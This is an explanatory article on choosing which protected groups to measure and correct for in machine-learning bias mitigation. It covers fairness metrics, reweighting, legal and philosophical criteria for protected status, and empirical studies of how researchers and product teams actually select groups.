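# Choosing which groups to protect when reducing bias in machine learning

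## Why bias mitigation needs a list of groups

Bias mitigation means changing a machine-learning model's data, training or outputs to reduce differences between groups of people. Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use such models to estimate who will probably repay a loan, who needs extra care or whose benefit claim an official should check again. The scores are often worse for some groups than for others, and researchers have published hundreds of papers on narrowing the gaps. Most of the methods require somebody to name the groups first. A correction for sex brings the results of men and women closer together, but it is not designed to reduce differences by age, disability or ethnicity. People who differ in those respects may benefit, be harmed or be unaffected.

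A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race, age or disability, on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. A group is the people who share one value of a protected attribute, such as women or people over 60. A subgroup is defined by several attributes, as with non-white women, and gaps between subgroups can be wider than those on any single attribute. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that grants the favourable outcome to 50% of white men, 40% of non-white men, 30% of white women and 20% of non-white women. If the four subgroups are the same size, the gap is 20 percentage points between men and women and 10 between white and non-white people, but 30 between white men and non-white women.

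Deleting the protected attribute usually doesn't remove the need to choose groups, because other columns carry much the same information. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained decision trees on four datasets with and without the protected attribute. On US census data, where the task is to predict who earns over $50,000, the gap in favourable predictions between men and women was 16.5 percentage points with the sex column and 16.7 without it. The same data include a "relationship" column whose values include husband and wife. On the Dutch census of 2001, deletion reduced the gap from 35 points to about 18.

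### Measuring a gap

Disaggregated evaluation means measuring a model's performance separately for each group. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows why a single overall figure is not enough. If a test set has 90 people from group A and 10 from group B, a model that is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B is 90% accurate overall.

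Performance can mean several things, though. Suppose a model flags benefit claims for investigation, and 100 men and 100 women have applied. The counts below are invented.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged (true positives, TP) | 32 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged (false positives, FP) | 12 | 12 |
| Wrongly passed (false negatives, FN) | 8 | 4 |
| Rightly passed (true negatives, TN) | 48 | 68 |

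Four measures, each calculated per group and then subtracted, recur in the literature:

- The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. Here that means not being flagged, so the formula is (TN + FN) / total: 56% for men and 72% for women, a difference of 16 points.
- The true positive rate is TP / (TP + FN), the share of people who should be flagged whom the model does flag. It is 80% for both, so the difference is zero.
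- The false positive rate is FP / (FP + TN): among people who should not be flagged, the share who are. It is 20% for men and 15% for women.
- The false positive share is FP / total, wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in the group. It is 12% for both.

In lending, a positive prediction usually favors the applicant, so the selection rate is (TP + FP) / total. A gap in true positive rates then means that creditworthy people in one group get loans less often than creditworthy people in the other.

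So this model treats the sexes equally on two measures and disadvantages men on the other two. This is because 40 of the men should be flagged but only 20 of the women, so the same 12 mistakes are spread over fewer blameless men. The false positive rate is the right measure for a blameless man who wants to know his own risk, while the share is right for an official who wants to know how heavily mistaken investigations fall on men as a whole. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports' investigation of that city's model, explains that when groups really differ in how many people should be flagged, closing the gap on one measure can open it on another.

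### Three places to intervene

Developers can try to reduce bias by changing the training data, the training process or the finished model's outputs. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 publications, of which 123 deal with the data, 212 with training and 56 with outputs. Some fall into more than one category.

Reweighting, which Kamiran and Calders describe, works on the data: it gives training examples different weights so that group and outcome become statistically independent.

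*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) reduces bias during training by using two networks. The predictor learns the task, and the adversary learns to predict the protected attribute from the predictor's output. Each training step adjusts the predictor's weights to lower its own error and raise the adversary's. If the adversary does no better with the predictor's output than without it, that output carries no information about the attribute, and selection rates are equal across groups. Giving the adversary the true label as well makes the method equalise error rates instead. On the census income data, this version brought the error rates of men and women to within about 1% of each other.

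Post-processing methods adjust a model's outputs without changing the model. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) take a model's score and set a different cut-off for each group. If 80% of the people who would repay a loan score above the cut-off in one group, but only 60% do in another, the lender moves the cut-offs until the two percentages match. Equalising false positive rates at the same time can require some randomness in decisions near the cut-off. The method needs only the score, the true outcome and each person's group.

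These methods differ in when they use the protected attribute. Separate cut-offs require it for every applicant at the moment of decision, while reweighting requires it only in training, which Kamiran and Calders prefer, partly because an organisation may be held legally responsible for decisions that openly use sex or ethnicity. But in each case a person has to specify the attribute beforehand. For example, the reweighting function in AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, requires a list of "unprivileged" groups and a list of "privileged" ones, with no default for either.

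### Reweighting, step by step

The weight for a training example from group *a* with label *y* is

w(a, y) = P(a) P(y) / P(a, y)

The numerator is how often that combination would occur if group and label were independent, and the denominator is how often it actually occurs in the data. Combinations that are rarer than they would be under independence get a weight above 1, and more common ones get a weight below 1.

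Suppose the training data contain 100 men and 100 women, and that 60 of the men and 20 of the women have the favourable label. Men make up half the data, and 80 of the 200 labels, or 40%, are favourable. If sex and label were independent, men with the favourable label would make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the data. They actually make up 30%, so each of them gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.67. The same calculation gives the weights for the other three combinations of sex and label.

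| | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, favourable | 60 | 0.67 | 40 |
| Men, unfavourable | 40 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Women, favourable | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Women, unfavourable | 80 | 0.75 | 60 |

In the weighted data, 40% of each sex has the favourable label. The labels are unchanged, but during training an error on a woman with a favourable label now counts three times as much as an error on a man with one.

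Equal training data do not guarantee equal predictions. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, ran 3,000 rounds of simulation and found that reweighting roughly halved the gap in positive predictions, for instance from 3.8 points to 1.7. They also worked out what the weights do inside a logistic regression that includes group membership. Each group's predicted log-odds shift by

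logit P(Y = 1) − logit P(Y = 1 | group)

where logit p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Both groups move toward the overall rate, so one goes up and the other comes down. The smaller group moves further, since the larger one dominates the overall rate. The simulations had a medical setting in mind, where a positive prediction means that a patient gets attention. When the group with more real cases was a minority of 20%, the share of its cases that the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. Overall accuracy barely moved. The labels in these simulations were correct by construction, however. Where a group's cases are under-recorded, say because doctors screen its members less often, the upward shift may repair an error in the data.

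The formula uses only group and label. A woman with a favourable label gets a weight of 2 whether she is 25 or 70, and whether or not she is disabled. Here, men and women are the selected groups, meaning the ones the correction takes into account, and people over 60 are an unselected group.

Kamiran and Calders' worked example shows that correcting for sex can widen the gap between ethnic groups, which the formula ignores. The example lists ten job applicants with their sex, ethnicity and result. Four of the five men and two of the five women succeeded, a gap of 40 points that the weights for sex reduce to zero. The same weights widen the gap between native and non-native applicants from 58 points to 70, because the only rejected man was non-native and now counts twice, while both successful women were native and now count one and a half times each. Ten people are too few to prove much, but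 Chen and colleagues tested 11 methods on five real datasets and found that correcting for one attribute reduced fairness on another in 57.5% of cases on average.

Putting every attribute into *a* would create too many subgroups for the data. Sex and ethnicity, with two values each, make four subgroups and eight weights. Five such attributes make 32 subgroups and 64 weights, some of which will be based on only a few people or none. Correcting for one attribute at a time does not solve this because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the weights for the second attribute can undo the correction for the first.

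### Four decisions inside "choosing groups"

The most visible decision is which attributes to include. Kamiran and Calders corrected the census income data for sex, although the same file has columns for race, age and native country. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared 17 methods in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* and found that their effectiveness depended partly on which protected attribute the developer picked.

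Someone then has to divide each attribute into categories. Age has no natural cutoff, and Lighthouse Reports obtained results for Amsterdam's model with age split at 30, 40 and 50. Race and gender are harder to divide because they are contested social categories, and the people who keep records often assign them without asking the person concerned. An evaluator can use a visible trait such as skin tone instead, but Barocas and colleagues warn that this makes it difficult to conclude anything about race itself. Many methods also require exactly two categories. Kamiran and Calders get two by keeping the disadvantaged group and merging everyone else into one.

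That merger also implicitly sets the comparison group. Suppose three groups of equal size have selection rates of 30%, 30% and 60%. The first group is 15 percentage points behind everybody else combined, but 30 points behind the best-placed group. The result also depends on which people are counted. A hiring model's results for women look different against all applicants, qualified applicants or the working population. Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology examined fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. According to *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, in the university's magazine Cursor, Weerts concluded that these methods can measure a difference between men and women but cannot determine what the reference population should be. The choice of reference population therefore has to be justified on other grounds.

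Finally, a developer can measure a gap without correcting it. The list of groups to measure can reasonably be much longer than the list to correct for, because correction changes decisions about people and measurement alone does not. Amsterdam, for example, had figures by gender, age, nationality and parenthood, but corrected for nationality only. Measurement still requires data on who belongs to which group, and Barocas and colleagues note that some people may not want such data to exist.

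Once a developer has made these decisions, three questions remain. The first is who was left out and whether there was a good reason. The second is how the correction affects those people. The third is who checks the choice, since a developer who picks the groups can pick ones that make the model look fair.

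## What gives a group a claim to be on the list

Whether a developer had a good reason to leave a group out depends on what entitles a group to be included. Anti-discrimination law is an obvious source, but legal lists differ and few come with an explanation. Foran (2022), in *Grounding Unlawful Discrimination*, points out that most legal frameworks name some attributes without giving a test for recognising others. Philosophers and legal scholars have proposed several tests, which favour different groups.

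### What the legal lists contain

*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) compares eight lists of protected characteristics, from six human rights charters and declarations, US law on fair lending and EU law on fair hiring. Religion, race and sex appear in all eight, if "creed" counts as religion and "gender" as sex, but the lists differ on other characteristics.

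| Attribute | Lists that name it, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Religion, race, sex | 8 |
| Language | 6 |
| Disability | 5 |
| Property or wealth | 5 |
| Social origin | 5 |
| Age | 4 |
| Sexual orientation | 3 |
| Genetic features | 1 (EU Charter of Fundamental Rights) |
| Receipt of public assistance | 1 (US fair lending) |

Being named in only a few of the compared documents is weak evidence against a group's claim. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights names neither disability nor age, but it dates from 1948. Only the EU Charter names genetic features, but the comparison does not cover a separate US law that forbids employers and health insurers from discriminating based on genetic information.

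The Universal Declaration's list is also open. It ends with "or other status", which leaves room for attributes its drafters did not name. The lists in the EU's equality directives are closed. Sandra Wachter's *Theory of Artificial Immutability* reviews cases in which people asked the European Court of Justice to extend them. The court refused to add sickness in 2006 and obesity in 2014, although it accepted that obesity could count where it amounts to a disability. In 2016 it ruled against a gay man whose partner could receive a survivor's pension only if the two had formed a civil partnership before he turned 60, which was impossible because civil partnerships were not yet legal. The court held that age and sexual orientation do not combine into a new protected category when neither shows discrimination by itself. A closed list can therefore leave out a subgroup even if it names every attribute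 that defines that subgroup.

Open lists don't settle which groups belong on them either. Courts add an attribute only if it resembles those already listed, and someone has to decide which similarities count.

### Five answers

One answer is that the list should protect groups that have been held down and still are. In the philosopher Sophia Moreau's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* summarises, a subordinated group has less power than others, its complaints are taken less seriously, and it meets with contempt and stereotypes. Ordinary arrangements also suit other people and make its members look abnormal. This explains why some errors matter more than others. A lender that wrongly refuses someone whom landlords and employers also turn away adds to a pattern, while wrongly refusing someone with green eyes does not. But new kinds of mistreatment have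 no history, so Iyiola Solanke, whose work Wachter discusses, asks about stigma. Her ten questions include whether a label invites stereotypes, whether the people who carry it have little social power, and whether they lose access to key resources. Overweight people could join the list on this test, and divorced people could leave it as attitudes change.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that a group has a claim if it is socially salient, meaning that people's beliefs about who belongs to it shape how they deal with one another in many areas of life. Groups defined by race, sex or religion qualify, but those defined by eye colour don't. An employer who refuses to hire people with green eyes may behave just as badly as a racist one, but the victims can usually find work elsewhere because other employers don't share the prejudice. Foran objects that the definition doesn't specify how much salience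 is enough, and that murderers and bigots are socially salient too. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts the vagueness because the concept of discrimination is itself vague. Foran would also require that the salience come from the widespread attitude that some people are worth less than others, and that the characteristic be morally irrelevant, meaning that it should not affect how well a person's life goes.

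A simpler test is whether people can change the characteristic. It seems unfair to penalise anyone for something they did not choose and cannot change, such as their race, age or, in many cases, disability. People can change their religion, yet it is on all eight lists. Intelligence is arguably innate, yet universities may select for it. Defenders of the test can widen it to cover choices that nobody should have to give up, such as a faith or a pregnancy. The test then depends mostly on a judgement about which choices matter, and much less on whether people can change the characteristic.

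Other writers look at who is badly off now. Lippert-Rasmussen and Richard Arneson defend the view that a harm is worse when it falls on people who already have less. Tarunabh Khaitan, whom Wachter also discusses, argues that a group's disadvantage must be substantial, lasting and felt in several parts of life, but need not have a historical or even a human cause. It could result from a natural disaster. This approach lets a list follow current evidence, but it risks including too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of low intelligence, which is associated with poverty but which a university may surely consider. Khaitan's theory reduces this risk by covering only groups defined by characteristics that are morally irrelevant or that people have reason to value, such as a religion.

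On the last answer, a group's claim depends on what this particular system does to it, regardless of the group's standing in society. Benjamin Eidelson argues that discrimination is wrong when a decision-maker fails to give someone's interests their due weight, and that this can happen over any trait. If so, a developer who finds a large gap cannot dismiss it because the group has no history of oppression. But almost every model does worse for some group if one divides people finely enough, and private firms have no general duty to be rational. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman offer a way to narrow the claim by arguing that an isolated arbitrary decision is usually no moral concern, but that arbitrariness on a scale that shuts people out of opportunities requires a justification. On this view, an odd hiring model might be acceptable at one employer but not if every large employer used it.

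### Protection for everyone or for the disadvantaged

Legal lists mostly name attributes, such as sex, rather than groups, such as women. This matters because the salience and immutability of sex are reasons to protect men as well as women, whereas subordination and need are reasons to protect only the group that experiences them.

In June 2025, the US Supreme Court took the symmetric side in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, alleged that a state agency had denied her a promotion and demoted her because of her sexual orientation. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Ames v. Ohio Dep’t of Youth Servs*, she lost in the lower courts because she had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. Five federal appeals courts imposed this requirement only on plaintiffs from majority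 groups, and all nine justices rejected it. OPB's *Supreme Court makes it easier to claim ‘reverse discrimination’ in employment* (2025) quotes Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's reasoning that Congress gave the same protections to every "individual". The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Ames had suffered discrimination.

The principle matters for bias mitigation, although the case did not involve an algorithm, because most corrections affect both groups. If an employer lowers the cut-off score for women only, a man just below the old cut-off can say that he would have got the interview had he been a woman. Under *Ames*, he need not meet a higher standard of proof than a woman would, though the case does not establish that he would win. Symmetry also answers only half of the developer's question. Under symmetry, the developer should look for gaps by sex and treat a ten-point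 gap against men the same as one against women.

Supporters of asymmetric protection think that last step is a mistake. Hellman's example is a rule that rewards seniority, which is neutral on its face but still disadvantages women where employers used to exclude them, because they have had less time to build up years of service. Treating everyone alike can therefore preserve an unfair starting point. Khaitan accepts that dominant groups may lose out for a time while the law closes such gaps. But on this view it is hard to explain what is wrong when an employer rejects a man because of his sex.

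Foran suggests how both sides can be partly right. An attribute gets onto the list because of attitudes that mostly target minorities, and discrimination against minorities usually does more damage. But once the attribute is on the list, disadvantaging someone from the majority because of it is also disrespectful. That seems a sound basis for letting anyone complain. A developer with limited time still need not treat all gaps as equally urgent, and the asymmetric argument is the better guide to which to fix first.

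### Groups that only an algorithm would form

All but the last of the five answers apply only to groups that somebody has noticed. Wachter argues that algorithms sort people into groups that no law names and that often have no name. Some Dutch insurers charge more for flats with certain number-letter combinations, such as 4A. Lenders can judge creditworthiness by how fast a person scrolls through a website or whether they use capital letters in a form. Other models rely on patterns of mouse movements or pixels that nobody could describe. These groups have no history of oppression and no stigma, and they may disappear when the developer retrains the model.

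Wachter nonetheless thinks that the harm is of the kind anti-discrimination law exists to prevent. People can work towards a loan or a university place only if they know roughly what counts and can do something about it. An algorithmic group takes that control away, so membership works like a characteristic one is born with. Wachter calls this "artificial immutability" and traces it to five sources:

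- opacity, where people do not know which criteria apply;
- vagueness, as when a bank discloses that online behaviour matters but not which behaviour helps;
- instability, where the criteria keep changing;
- involuntary or invisible data, such as eye movements in a video interview;
- the lack of any social concept for the group.

This is a convincing description of what is objectionable about such systems, but it includes too many people when used to decide who belongs on a list. Residents of flat 4A, applicants who type without capitals, and cardholders whose spending resembles that of fraudsters all qualify, because none of them knows the criterion or can plan around it. Yet a bank may have good reason to check the cardholders. The flat 4A residents' neighbours, who pay less because their flat number has no letter, have no more control over their price, so they qualify too. Disclosing a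 rule can also change whether a group qualifies without changing what its members lose. Dog owners are an artificially immutable group if a lender secretly marks them down, but they stop being one when the lender publishes the rule, because owning a dog is then a choice again.

Wachter says that the theory leaves open which uses are justified, and proposes a separate "right to reasonable inferences" to address this. The decision-maker would have to show in advance that the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant to the decision, and that the method is accurate. The last two conditions would exclude many arbitrary criteria, but the first raises the original problem again because it requires a theory of which data are acceptable.

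Creel and Hellman's point about scale is more useful for separating strong claims from weak ones. Residents of flat 4A have little to complain of if one insurer adds a small surcharge, but people whom every lender refuses because they don't type capital letters have lost access to credit. Even then, protected status may be the wrong remedy, because the developer can delete the column that records capital letters, which is simpler than correcting for people who don't use them.

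### Poverty and who deserves help

Poor people are a named group with a history and a social stigma, but their legal position is still uncertain. Five of the six charters and declarations protect social origin as well as property or wealth. Quebec protects "social condition". But neither property nor social origin appears on the US lending list or the EU hiring list, the two lists that deal directly with loans and jobs.

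Simson and colleagues argue that property differs from every other protected attribute because people associate it with merit. Many see wealth as earned and poverty as a personal failing, and they sort the poor into those who deserve help and those who don't. Simson and colleagues say this discourages researchers from correcting for poverty and even from measuring how models treat poor people. Wealth also tends to be either an input to the model, as in credit scoring, or the thing the model predicts, as with the census income data.

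The argument from desert, which holds that people responsible for their disadvantage should not be protected, is weaker than its influence suggests. A credit model has no information about whether someone is poor because of idleness, illness or a factory closure, so it cannot separate the deserving from the undeserving. Nobody chooses their social origin, and if being able to change a characteristic ruled out protection, religion would have to be removed from every list. The argument also gives no reason to avoid measuring how a model treats poor people, because measurement does not redistribute anything.

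A better objection is that income affects whether people can repay. Foran makes a similar point about disability, which is morally irrelevant in general but a proper reason not to hire a blind pilot. Lending equally often to rich and poor would leave some borrowers with debts that they can't pay. This objection concerns which measure to equalise. Suppose that a lender has 1,000 applicants on low incomes, of whom 500 would repay, and 1,000 others, of whom 800 would. It approves 250 of the 500 and 720 of the 800. The difference in repayment justifies giving fewer loans to low-income applicants, but not refusing half of the creditworthy ones while refusing only a tenth of the other creditworthy applicants. Equalising true positive rates would address that gap without requiring equal selection rates.

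### One lender, three groups

Suppose the same lender also knows its applicants' race and whether they are disabled. The figures below, again invented, cover the 1,300 applicants who would repay. A person can appear in more than one row.

| Group | Would repay | Refused | Refusal rate | Rate for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white | 300 | 100 | 33% | 23% |
| Disabled | 100 | 40 | 40% | 24% |
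| Low income | 500 | 250 | 50% | 10% |

Correcting for all three at once would create eight subgroups, some too small to give reliable results. The lender decides it can correct for only one.

If a group's claim depends on past and continuing subordination, race comes first in a country where lenders or the state used to keep ethnic minorities out of credit and housing. Disability may come close behind. Low-income applicants have a claim to the extent that people look down on them and ignore their complaints, which Moreau's account allows for.

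Race and disability qualify for the list under social salience, and low income probably does too, because all three affect how people treat one another in many settings. That criterion is little help to the lender in choosing between them. Race and most disabilities have a stronger claim than income under immutability, because people can at least sometimes change their income.

Present need is a reason to protect people with low incomes, although the neediest applicants may be those who are both poor and disabled. The lender's own record is another reason. The gap for low income is 40 percentage points, compared with 16 for disability and 10 for race, and 250 of the 330 people whom the model wrongly refuses have low incomes.

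The US fair-lending list includes race, disability and receipt of public assistance but not low income, so a US lender has a legal reason to deal with the two smaller gaps first. But better-off applicants could not easily complain about a correction for income, since the list does not protect them on the basis of income.

With these figures, low-income applicants have the best claim to the single correction, unless the law requires the lender to act on race or disability, or other lenders are refusing the same non-white or disabled applicants. Whichever group it picks, the lender should then measure all three gaps again.

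## How the list is drawn up in practice

Developers rarely have figures for every group when they decide which ones to protect. A group may already have been left out because nobody collected the data that would identify its members, because nobody used that data, or because someone merged the group with others to simplify the analysis. Some developers deliberately choose groups that make a model look fair, but a group can be left out in any of these ways without that intent.

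The most detailed evidence comes from Simson and colleagues, who traced how 142 publications on fair classification used 36 tabular datasets. The publications appeared at machine-learning and fairness conferences between 2014 and June 2021. Counting each publication's use of a dataset as one experiment gave 280 experiments. This evidence covers research rather than deployed systems, but developers take many of their methods and benchmarks from such papers.

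### Data that nobody collected

None of the 36 datasets recorded religion, which is on all eight of the legal lists compared earlier. Only three recorded anything about disability or health.

The choice of groups depends partly on privacy law, which restricts the use of some attributes much more than others. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data, with exceptions. Religion, health and ethnic origin are special categories, but sex and age are not. A European company can therefore usually compare men with women using its ordinary records, but it needs a special justification to compare Muslims with Christians. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act restricts what employers may ask about disability. Another US law requires mortgage lenders to report data that help reveal discrimination, but these don't include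 religion.

These rules protect people who have good reason to keep their faith or illnesses out of an employer's records, but they also make it harder for the employer to notice that a model rejects those people. Race is sometimes a rough substitute for religion, since many congregations are racially homogeneous. It works badly for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin, because US statistics have traditionally counted them as white.

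When lenders have an accepted way to estimate one attribute, they can neglect the others. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how US financial institutions test for discrimination. Except for mortgages, lenders generally do not know their borrowers' self-reported race, so many estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses a person's surname and address to calculate the probability that they belong to each racial group. The federal consumer finance regulator had indicated in a white paper that lenders could use this method. Lenders have no established equivalent for most other attributes, and one interviewee described data on disability as much harder to collect. Black and colleagues add that having an accepted estimate gives lenders a reason not to ask borrowers their race. The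 law may also discourage lenders from asking, because those that collect demographic data must then test for discrimination.

Company and customer policies can be as restrictive as the law. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams and surveyed 267 practitioners. Companies that make software for US schools usually cannot collect pupils' demographics, because school or district policies and federal student-privacy law prohibit it. Figures for a whole school are a poor substitute because, as one interviewee pointed out, perhaps only the gifted or the remedial pupils use the product. A team working on automated hiring built a tool that guessed sex and ethnicity from names and IP addresses, but found it unreliable and decided against using it. Of the survey respondents who answered the question,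 70% said that tools for checking fairness without individual demographics would be very or extremely useful.

### Attributes that nobody used

Researchers also ignored attributes that their datasets recorded, so missing data explain only some of the omissions. Simson and colleagues could identify the protected attributes used in 233 experiments. None of these experiments used disability, although three datasets recorded it. Datasets more often included information on wealth or social position, but researchers seldom treated it as a protected attribute.

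Disability may be left out partly because it covers so many different conditions. Simson and colleagues suggest that researchers worried about oversimplifying it and turned to attributes that were easier to handle. The worry is reasonable, since a single "disabled" category groups a deaf applicant with one who has chronic pain, but leaving disability out simplifies even further by grouping both applicants with everyone else.

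Researchers also reuse the same few datasets. The census income data and a set of criminal-risk scores known as COMPAS together made up 55% of the experiments, so an attribute that neither contains is missing from most of the research. A new method is easier to compare with older ones if it is tested on the same data and attributes. Some of this copying has led to serious errors. Ten of 22 publications that used a well-known German credit dataset reported extracting each applicant's sex from a column that does not contain the necessary information.

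Because the collection ends in June 2021, Simson and colleagues also checked papers from 2023. They took papers with "fair" in the title from one leading machine-learning conference and one leading fairness conference, and kept those that measured fairness between groups. This check covered all kinds of data, not just tables. Religion was still absent, and disability, property and sexual orientation appeared only in isolated experiments. The census income data and COMPAS had fallen to about a third of dataset uses, largely because researchers had adopted Folktables, a newer collection drawn from US census surveys. The check is small, with about 64 dataset uses, but it shows no sign that researchers had started to include the neglected attributes.

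A broader review, *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), found only eight papers from those 15 years on algorithmic discrimination against disabled people. About 10% of the papers published in 2023 focused on a particular demographic group, compared with 2% to 6% in 2017–2019. Most of these group-specific papers dealt with race or gender. Work on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once has grown faster. The first two papers appeared in 2019, and another 18 followed in 2022 and 2023.

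### Small categories merged or deleted

Even when researchers use an attribute, they may not keep all of its categories. US courts use COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica published COMPAS scores for people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, with race recorded in six categories. Simson and colleagues found 69 publications that used the data, and 59 of them gave enough information to show how they handled race.

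| Treatment of the six racial categories | Publications |
|---|---|
| Kept all of them | 1 |
| Deleted the people in some categories | 38 |
| Merged some categories | 20 |

In 53 of the 59 publications, only two groups remained. Most often, the researchers had kept Black and white defendants and deleted everyone else. Only the publication that kept all six categories included Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups.

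Deleting a group leaves a study with no results for its members, although a court that adopted the model would still use it to score them. Merging the group with another can be more misleading because the combined figure seems to cover them. Suppose a model flags 30% of a group of 600 people and 60% of a group of 30. The combined rate is 31%, so the small group's much higher rate has almost no effect.

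Whether merging groups makes sense also depends on the attribute. Wang (2025) observes in *Identities are not Interchangeable* that research on fair machine learning usually reduces race to Black and white and gender to men and women. Multiracial people may fit within another racial category or need one of their own, depending on the setting. Non-binary people, by definition, fit neither of the other two gender categories.

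Simson and colleagues suspect that researchers make most of these choices for convenience, since many methods are simpler to apply and compare with two groups. Researchers sometimes say they use two groups only to simplify the notation, which implies that the method would work equally well with six, but they can't know that without testing it.

### Cut-offs and the Bank test

Researchers who treat age as a protected attribute must similarly decide where to divide the groups. Simson and colleagues studied the effects of this decision with a dataset about a Portuguese bank's telephone campaign, which researchers use to predict which customers will open a long-term deposit. Nine publications used the data in seven different ways. They used one of two versions of the dataset, with age, job or marital status as the protected attribute. Those that used age divided it into two groups, with three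 different divisions among them.

One of the three splits puts people aged 25 to 60 in one group and everyone else in the other. This can hide unequal treatment of both the young and the old. If a model selects 10% of people under 25, 20% of people aged 25 to 60 and 30% of people over 60, and there are as many people under 25 as over 60, the selection rate is 20% in both groups of the split.

To find out how much such choices matter, Simson and colleagues trained 13 models under each of the seven combinations. They ranked the models by F1 score, a measure of accuracy that is high when a model finds most of the real depositors and wrongly flags few other people. They also ranked the models by fairness, measured as the gap in true positive rates between groups. They then compared the rankings across combinations, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when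 they are unrelated.

| Models ranked by | Mean correlation between combinations |
|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.747 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0.04 |

A developer would therefore choose roughly the same models for accuracy whichever combination they used, but very different ones for fairness. In one run, the second-fairest model under one combination was the second least fair under another. Fairness rankings were also unstable in tests of methods designed to reduce bias.

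However, the 0.04 figure overstates the effect of arbitrary cut-offs. Some of the combinations use different attributes, and a model that treats age groups alike may not treat married and single people alike. Chance also affects the true positive rate, which uses only the customers who really opened a deposit. Rankings by selection rate, which uses all customers, were more stable. But a claim that one model is fairer than another still means little unless the developer says which groups they compared. In 9% of the prediction experiments that Simson and colleagues examined, readers could not work out what the protected attribute was.

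### How product teams choose

Companies use their own data and have customers to consider. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, studied 33 practitioners in ten teams at three technology companies, who were building products such as text prediction, chatbots and fraud detection. Seven of the teams planned a disaggregated evaluation in two workshops. Each team thought of more affected people than one evaluation could cover, so the researchers asked how they would set priorities. Setting priorities caused more argument than any other part of the workshops.

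Several participants wanted to start with the most serious harms, the criterion with the best moral justification. But most teams had no regular contact with the people their products might harm, so they would have had to guess how serious the harms were. One participant suggested multiplying the severity of the harm by the share of users who belong to the group. That formula can rank a small group below a larger one even if each of its members suffers far more. For example, a harm of severity 10 to 1% of users scores 0.1, while a harm of severity 1 to 20% of users scores 0.2.

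Three of the seven teams also considered how easily they could fix a problem. One participant gave the example of British English, which the team could deal with quickly, although the product probably served other groups worse. Convenience can also favour less privileged groups, as when a team working on résumés gave the highest priority to people who dictate them because it was already working with an accessibility group.

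Other participants worried about bad publicity, such as newspaper headlines or offensive chatbot replies spreading on social media. This worry gives companies a reason to act before anyone complains, but it favours groups that can attract attention online.

Commercial priorities had the most direct effect. The fraud-detection team let its customers, which were money-transfer companies, decide what counted as good performance. The people whose payments the system might wrongly block had no part in that decision. Teams that made language products usually launched first in the most valuable markets. One product manager worried that people who got a productivity tool two years late because of their language would fall further behind.

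Without outside advice, teams relied on their own members' experience to decide who might be at risk. Some considered asking colleagues for demographic data, although one participant noted that this data would cover only people who type and talk like the developers.

Madaio and colleagues observed teams planning an evaluation, so their study does not show what the teams later measured or corrected. The researchers asked the teams to continue the work between the two workshops, which were two to six weeks apart, but none had discussed it again by the second. Several participants wanted their company to issue a standard list of groups that individual teams could adapt.

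The survey by Holstein and colleagues suggests that the uncertainty is widespread. Of those who answered the question, 62% said help identifying the relevant groups would be very or extremely useful. The right groups depend on the product, and the law may not name them. For software that grades essays, one interviewee thought the important distinction might be whether the writer is a native speaker. Even a team that knows which group is affected may not be able to fix the problem. One image-captioning team received complaints that its system misidentified celebrities from some countries, but nobody on the team could recognise, say, Taiwanese celebrities well enough to correct the training data.

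For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners with projects in 23 countries. They did not mention fairness when recruiting, which probably made the sample less skewed towards people who already care about it. When asked for an example of a fairness concern from their work, 13 participants talked about the quality or balance of their data, and only four about the influence of sensitive attributes on the model. One thought that a model was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. Most used no formal technique to make their models fairer. The study suggests that many developers never consider which groups to protect, but it probably overstates the neglect in areas such as hiring or credit, because some participants worked on subjects such as wireless communication, where protected attributes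 may never come up.

Business constraints also limit specialists. For *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025) interviewed 21 experts in the field and examined how these constraints, which many published frameworks leave out, affect the evaluation of fairness.

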